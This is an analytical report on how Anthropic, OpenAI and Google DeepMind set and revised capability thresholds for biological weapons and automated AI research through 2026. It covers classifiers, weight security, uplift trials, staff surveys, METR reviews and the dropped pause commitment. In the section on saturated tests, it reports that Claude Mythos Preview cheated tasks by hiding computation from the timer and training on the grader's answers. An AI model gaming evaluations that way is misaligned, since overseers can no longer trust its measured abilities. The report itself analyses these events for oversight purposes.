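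Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's restrictions on many questions. Its advisers had told it that making a weapon takes long, repeated help, so it did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a separate report, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards gave less protection against threats that need only a little guidance, or that involve routes to a weapon it had not focused on.

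Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and had contractors watch forums and black markets for them. It aimed to fix any it found within days or weeks.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and their access expired after a limited time. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are very large files, so a slow transfer gives the company time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take about 28 hours. Anthropic called this control preliminary. It had 5.2% of its employees working on security, just within the 5% to 10% that its policy expected.

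### The insiders left out

Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version, 2.2, excluded every insider working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", a term Anthropic defined as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered theft by an employee in an unrelated job, but probably not by an engineer who ran the models every day.

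Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought these employees made little difference to the risk. In its public log, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

Critics thought Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard and had lowered it just in time. They also doubted the change was minor, because Anthropic had not said how many employees the definition covered. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a system that can't withstand a dishonest engineer may not withstand a hacker with that engineer's password.

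Anthropic's argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the model, but weaker if the thief publishes it, since a single theft would then give many people the unguarded access that Anthropic was worried about. It is harder to say whether Anthropic ever breached its policy. It may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. In its changelog, Anthropic explains why it considered the exclusion safe, but not why it made the change that week.

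### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in advance that its models were nearing the same line. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, it said that it was adding safeguards as its models improved and would host a biodefence summit in July. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that executives expected forthcoming models to reach the High level. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development* (2025). The technology site BGR noted that OpenAI still rated o3 below High.

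OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology when it released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and operate a computer, on 17 July. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was turning on the safeguards as a precaution. Like Anthropic, it acted without waiting for the firm finding that its framework describes.

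Google DeepMind sets an early warning threshold below each Critical Capability Level. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, had enough technical knowledge to reach the early warning threshold for weapons. It did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level, but it added protections anyway. An early warning lets a company report a definite result without claiming to know whether the model is dangerous. To judge what that result means, outsiders need to know how far the warning threshold is from the level considered dangerous.

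### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had foreseen in its policy that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could neither rule out a danger nor show that a model was close to posing it. In February 2026, Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about virology is much easier than growing a virus.

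Testing people in a real laboratory is the obvious way to check whether a model has reached the threshold. The trials so far differ greatly in their size and tasks.

| Trial | Participants and task | With an AI model | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's laboratory pilot, 2024 | 8 people following basic biology procedures | No sign of uplift | Did surprisingly well |
| Anthropic's planning trial, 2025 | 8 to 10 people in each group writing a plan to acquire a weapon | 63% with Opus 4 | 25% |
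| Active Site's laboratory trial, June to August 2025 | 153 novices attempting the main steps of building a virus from its genetic code | 5.2% completed the core steps | 6.6% completed them |

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the pilot. Even the people without Claude did well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. It also warned that the experiment was very small and the procedures fairly basic. For the planning trials, Anthropic noted that a similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with AI and those written with only the internet, but models had improved a lot since then.

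The much larger trial by Active Site, a research organisation, suggests the opposite about tacit knowledge. Almost everyone failed at the harder laboratory work, with or without AI. This is compatible with the planning trial, because a model can improve someone's plan without improving their technique. But it suggests that scores for written plans overstate what a novice could achieve.

The laboratory result is not very reassuring either. The percentages represent about four people against five, so few successes that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time Active Site published the results in February 2026. A trial of older models can't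 rule out danger from a newer one. Anthropic's other complaint about laboratory studies was that stronger models are available by the time the studies finish.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it wrote that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, was firmer than the company's earlier statements. It states that Anthropic's assessments show that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. The company had launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions, including many about ordinary health and schoolwork, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. It said that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The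 August update cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, but the model remained unusable for professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology. A broad filter therefore lets a developer release a model while it is still working out which uses are dangerous, though the restrictions affect biologists most.

### The redrawn lines

In February 2026, Anthropic changed both the thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one, in version 3.0 of its policy. It replaced CBRN-3 and the higher CBRN-4, which it had added in 2025, with separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons. It changed the threshold for novel weapons again on 26 May, in version 3.3.

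| Change | What it lets through | What it newly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Radiological and nuclear weapons removed (3.0) | Help with a nuclear device or a radioactive "dirty bomb" | Nothing |
| Lower line limited to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" (3.0) | Help with a poison or germ that could kill only a few people | Nothing |
| Higher line limited to novel weapons, but no longer to state programmes (3.0) | Greatly speeding up a state's work on known weapons | Help for a well-funded private group designing a new weapon |
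| Novel line requires a model to replace scarce experts (3.3) | Significant help that falls short of replacing them | Replacing an expert on a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 |

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic gave no reason for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds. OpenAI's reasons for doing the same ten months earlier apply less well to a dirty bomb, which needs radioactive material but no secret design. The change may have had little practical effect so far, because the ASL-3 classifiers initially covered only biology, and GovAI confirms that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both remaining thresholds. But the policy no longer sets a level of nuclear or radiological ability at which Anthropic must do more.

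Read literally, the old wording of the lower threshold covered any chemical or biological weapon, however small. Limiting it to catastrophic weapons brought it closer to what Anthropic was already testing, since Anthropic had always concentrated on pandemics. After the change to the higher threshold, a model that helps experts with known weapons but is of no use to novices would, on paper, meet neither threshold. A model that can help experts would probably help novices too, so the lower threshold should cover most such cases.

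The rewording in May matters more. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the line if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds such projects back. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. A model crosses the line if it lets that team do everything from designing the agent to spreading it without such a specialist. The weapon's consequences now need only be comparable to those of COVID-19.

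So Anthropic's new threshold requires less harm but more ability. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat more closely, and the new wording does give evaluators something clearer to look for, namely the point at which a team would still need the missing specialist. MCNAIR's review of a later model found that Anthropic's decision rested mostly on experts and non-experts who worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. As with the lower threshold, quick automated tests were no longer enough.

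Soon after the change, Anthropic applied the new wording to Claude Mythos 5 and judged that the model did not cross the novel-weapons line, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The February wording had described something close to this, though Anthropic might still have kept the model below the old line by arguing that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19. It did not need that argument under the May wording, because a model can give a great deal of help without replacing the specialist.

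## 2025 to 2026: the threshold for AI that does AI research

Anthropic has another threshold, for models that could take over the company's research. If AI can improve AI, each model may help build the next one sooner, and other dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and has since reworded it four times. On 10 November 2026, it disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold.

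### Five wordings in under two years

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One threshold: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
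| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, or doubling the rate of progress compared with the rate expected without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but the rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI |

Splitting the threshold let Anthropic set a different response for each ability. At AI R&D-4, it had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. AI R&D-5 required much stronger security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also quantified AI R&D-5. It estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one year would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth (35²).

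On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but warned that this was getting hard to establish. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the threshold. Much of what the threshold required remained, because the new policy had a separate threshold for AI systems with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic had also promised a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. But the policy no longer had a threshold for AI that could replace a junior researcher but not the whole staff. Anthropic now writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

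Version 3.1 settled an ambiguity that readers had found in version 3.0. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or only that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach. It said on its website that the new definition did not significantly change the policy's substance, though in the policy's changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to the definition.

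### How the current threshold works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) offers two ways to meet the threshold. One is that models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as up to five times what those employees cost. Anthropic gives no reason for choosing five. This test is far more demanding than AI R&D-4, which a model could have met by doing the job of one entry-level researcher.

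The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes, or expects, AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. That rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
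4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company's effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, with computation and better algorithms each contributing a factor of three. To double that rate, the company would have to reach 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year, so 18-fold growth would fall far short.

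If AI speeds up the work on algorithms but the company can't get chips any faster than before, computation still grows threefold in a year, so algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to meet the threshold. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year. If AI only doubled the pace of work on algorithms, they would improve ninefold and effective compute would grow 27-fold, one and a half times the old rate. So a company could become much better at research without meeting the threshold.

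Version 3.4 also excludes a case that version 3.1 could have included. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, perhaps because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress multiply to ninefold. But the company would still fail the second condition, because its progress was already ninefold a year before AI contributed much. It would need 81-fold progress a year to pass.

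Anthropic argues for excluding this case because the trend might continue, and progress won't run away if whatever is slowing research keeps offsetting the help from AI. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. But the company in the example already gets half of its progress from AI, and if the obstacle were a temporary shortage of chips, progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended. The second condition also makes the threshold harder to reach after a period of fast progress from causes other than AI. Anthropic's version 3.4 would have been easier to defend if it had kept an earlier threshold for heavy dependence on AI.

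### The tests run out

Anthropic used to check for research ability mainly with automated tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. By the time it tested Claude Opus 4.6, models scored so well on these tasks that the results no longer showed the limits of their ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on all of the tasks, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card.

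| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times |
| Forecasting a series of numbers (a lower error is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Writing a new compiler | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

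The scores still rank models to some extent, though Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on three of the five tasks. Once a model has beaten the humans, the scores can't show that it is below the level of a human researcher. Mythos Preview found new ways to cheat. In one task it moved the computation where the timer did not count it, and in another it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic threw out those attempts, but researchers who rely on a model's results have to catch such cheating every time.

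Because the benchmarks were saturated, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees about Opus 4.6. None thought that three months of work on the software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. They estimated that the model raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR noted that the finding on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on this survey, and that one of the 16 had never answered the main question directly.

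Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of such work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6. That may be right, since people can misread a question. But if a company follows up only with employees who say that a model has crossed the threshold, it will correct only the mistakes that overstate the model's abilities.

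### How much a staff survey can show

METR (2026) considered the Opus 4.6 survey weak evidence because of its small sample, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and doubts about how accurately people make such judgements. Even if the 16 employees had been chosen at random, a result of none would be compatible with about 17% of the staff believing the opposite. But the sample size alone matters less than it seems, because the question is whether the model can do the job, and polling more people with the same blind spots would not answer it much better.

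People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may not apply to Anthropic's staff. But the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a good reason to distrust estimates that range from 30% to 700%.

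The survey is much more useful for judging whether a model can replace a researcher than whether progress has doubled. Anthropic's employees use its models for AI research every day, and they would probably notice if they could hand over a junior colleague's entire job. An engineer can also see that a task took one day instead of three, but not whether the task mattered to the next model or whether the whole company is moving faster.

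Anthropic also relied on what happened in practice. It found that Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted, but attributed this to causes other than AI's help with research. In the first weeks of use, staff had credited the model with several large advances, but these claims had not held up. The model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. This kind of checking is better than asking staff for their opinions because it tests the claims against the work, but outsiders can't repeat it because the work is secret.

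Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed other measures. Developers would report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first figure would show a company's growing dependence on AI even in the case that version 3.4 excludes.

### From "not yet" to "met"

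Anthropic's judgements became steadily less confident before they changed.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below AI R&D-4, but increasingly difficult to rule out |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Below the new threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Below, and not close to replacing research staff |
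| August 2026 | The models it had on 15 July | Below, but "less confident" than before |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Risk still low; well below its human researchers |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below, but uncertain |
| 10 November 2026 | Expected future models and the company's rate of progress | Threshold met |

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

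METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean growth of about 76-fold a year instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

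METR had more access for the broader study than outside evaluators usually get. It spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. For its check of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the published summary of that check.

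METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, 1.1 and 2.9 times correspond to 11-fold and 585-fold growth a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

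Even people who accepted the central estimate could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the first condition, because "the rate we'd expect" can be read in two ways. If it means the rate without AI, the expected rate is about 1.2 times the old pace, since the estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI was responsible for 80% of the increase. The required rate is twice that, or 2.4 times the old pace, so Anthropic had not met the condition. If it means the old trend, the required rate is twice the old pace, which Anthropic had roughly reached. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

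This result depended heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That danger is real if METR is right about the acceleration, but the public can't see the redacted evidence and has to rely on METR's judgement of it.

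Anthropic changed its public position in early November, mostly through its stock market filings. On 2 November it wrote that it might soon meet the threshold, and admitted that it had in the past noticed a large acceleration only afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, said that Anthropic was also considering another policy change to keep frontier development under human control. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

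Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in the model's system card, dated the day before. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count an acceleration it expects. This rule makes sense because by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the company has already done the research that produced it, and it may be too late to prepare.

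A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Zinner noted that the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A company selling shares may also have an incentive to exaggerate how powerful its technology will become, but METR had independently reached a similar estimate five days earlier, and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors.

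The determination also makes it unclear whether Anthropic must now get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. The policy requires one if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. In November Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not.

### Where models still fall short

None of this means that AI can do a researcher's whole job. Zinner reported that Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. Outsiders could test one of the harder parts of the job by asking a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one it had not seen.

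Failing the test would be evidence that a model couldn't fully replace human researchers, since a research team that couldn't come up with new methods would soon fall behind. It would be weaker evidence about whether the model could speed up research, because researchers could supply the ideas themselves and still move much faster if models wrote the code and ran the experiments. Evaluators would also need to find a discovery that each new model hadn't already read about.

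METR runs its own tests of public models for abilities relevant to AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these abilities were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, treated AI research as part of model autonomy. A model counted as High if it could carry out novel, open-ended machine learning tasks on the company's own production code, and Critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI's example of such research was finding and confirming a way to halve the computation needed for a given result.

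In April 2025 OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category and rewrote its High and Critical levels. A model now counts as High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It counts as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps OpenAI complete a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

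| | What a model has to do | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Help each researcher as much as an experienced engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI's Critical | Replace researchers with something better, or make progress five times as fast | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's threshold probably lies between these two. It is set at double the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level is set at five times the pace. If growth is normally ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a company moving five times as fast would grow about 59,000-fold a year. OpenAI could therefore speed up much more than Anthropic has before reaching the level at which it promises to stop.

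OpenAI's High level looks much closer. Giving every researcher a full-time engineer might roughly double what each one gets done, which is about the gain the median employee reported in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey. If OpenAI's models help its staff about as much, the company would need a good argument that the models are below High. Because the level is measured against 2024, it doesn't rise as researchers get used to better tools.

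OpenAI judged that GPT-5, in August 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, were both below its High threshold. It also described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". These claims are compatible, because a model can help build itself without meeting the standard for High, which is to be as useful to every researcher as an experienced engineer. But OpenAI's definition of High includes no measurement that outsiders could use to judge how close the model came.

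## February 2026: Anthropic rewrites what happens at a threshold

OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar promise in its first policy but removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It still has thresholds, but it no longer commits to stopping if it reaches one without the protections it thinks necessary. So when it announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, it did not automatically have to pause anything.

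### What Anthropic does and what it recommends

Version 3.0 centres on a table of thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks every leading developer should do. It writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
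|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards, or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same for well-resourced groups, which probably means security against theft by states |
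| AI with the opportunity for serious sabotage | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated AI research | Security research, records of all important AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review | A strong argument that covers states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

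For known weapons, the two columns differ little, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. The gap is widest for AI research, where Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even a team backed by a leading state would gain little from using or stealing its models. The developer should also have controls that stop its own chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Because AI systems may by then do much of the research behind a safety assessment, the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic plans to work on parts of this but does not promise to reach that standard before going further.

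Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors failed to match them. As GovAI points out, it now starts from a lower level and promises stricter safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do the same. It did not weaken the safeguards already in place.

The recommendations call for arguments rather than lists of controls, which Anthropic had come to find too rigid for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. Its preferred solution is for outside bodies, and eventually governments, to decide which arguments are adequate.

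### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic puts its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public document that it updates. The goals in the first Roadmap included exploratory "moonshot" security projects and a method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it has met them and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

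By 2 April, Anthropic had met two goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Both goals only required the company to start or write something. The bug bounty goal will be a better test of the Roadmap because it sets a standard that Anthropic could miss despite working hard.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all of the company's public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report the company has to say whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. GovAI thought that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

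Anthropic also has to admit when its models are dangerous, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is better than an unexplained appeal to marginal risk, but it still lets the company proceed.

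### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A heavily redacted report on a model that greatly helps people make weapons would therefore not require a review unless the model had also crossed the AI research threshold.

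The reviewer receives a version with almost no redactions and publishes an opinion on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, which the policy defines as a family or romantic relationship or a shared home. They also may not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.

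Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, partly to change these arrangements. In April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand a review of any Risk Report, even if the chief executive believes that no model has crossed the threshold. It also gave the trust the power to approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic had previously only consulted it about them. The trust can ask for the review to be private, in which case the public may learn nothing from it.

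Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report. Anthropic had previously promised to share the full report with all staff who have ordinary clearance, but it now has to show it to only 200 employees. The others see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made this change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. As a result, fewer people inside the company can object if the public version omits something important. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest, although Anthropic has said it is considering another change.

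### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy describes how Anthropic would respond to its competitors. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the AI research threshold.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
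| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and three other companies are about to build such a model, and only two of the three have excellent protections. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic considers this situation likely and gave it as its reason for rewriting the policy.

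The standard of evidence also makes delay less likely. In 2024 Anthropic accepted that it had to show a model was safely below a threshold, and that it would add protections if it was uncertain. Under the appendix, it has to stop only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, so it can continue when it is uncertain. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret, so it would be hard to find clear evidence that none of them is close behind.

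This appendix could soon matter, because Anthropic's November announcement relies on future models, which suggests that the company will soon have a highly capable one. Whether Anthropic must then delay depends on how far ahead it believes it is.

### What happened to the promise to pause

| Policy | Promise | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if a model nears ASL-3 before the protections are ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
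| Versions 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Another developer has passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Delay in the two situations above that depend on competitors | None |
| Version 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases | None |

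Anthropic widened the exception considerably in 2024. The original version covered a competitor so dangerous that Anthropic might need a powerful AI to defend against it. Version 2.0 required only that a competitor be less careful than Anthropic, although Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Readers disagree about how binding the promise was because they weigh these texts differently. The 2025 policy stated the promise in its opening sentence as a "public commitment" and put the exception in a footnote. GovAI concluded that all the old commitments had been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was firm and had failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, called the old commitments to pause "implied" but acknowledged that moving away from them was the biggest change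 in the new version. Others think the promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

The footnote shows that Anthropic never promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Its promise applied unless a situation arose in which careful developers paused while careless ones pressed on. When Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up a commitment that was still in force, rather than using an exception it already had.

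Since April, Anthropic has made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4, it says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even when the appendix doesn't require it. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders could not point to a decision that would break it.

### Would a pause by one company make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the company that stopped will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

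This is plausible, but it depends on how the others respond. Suppose each of five developers adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. If one pauses, the total falls to about 4%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it causes the other four to add more than one extra point between them, perhaps because customers and researchers move to them. If the company that pauses was very careful and added only 0.2 points, an increase of 0.2 points from the others would cancel the benefit. The argument is therefore strongest for the most careful company, but each company can believe that it is the most careful.

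The calculation also leaves out how a pause would affect others. GovAI argues that if Anthropic stopped, governments and competitors would see that it took the danger seriously, and they might act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. Nobody knows how large the effect of a pause would be, but Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help persuade others to act, and stopping would have been its most persuasive evidence.

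The argument from competition is weaker for protections that one company can introduce alone at reasonable cost. Anthropic did this with the ASL-3 safeguards and has kept them as a commitment of its own.

### Safeguards that no company can build alone

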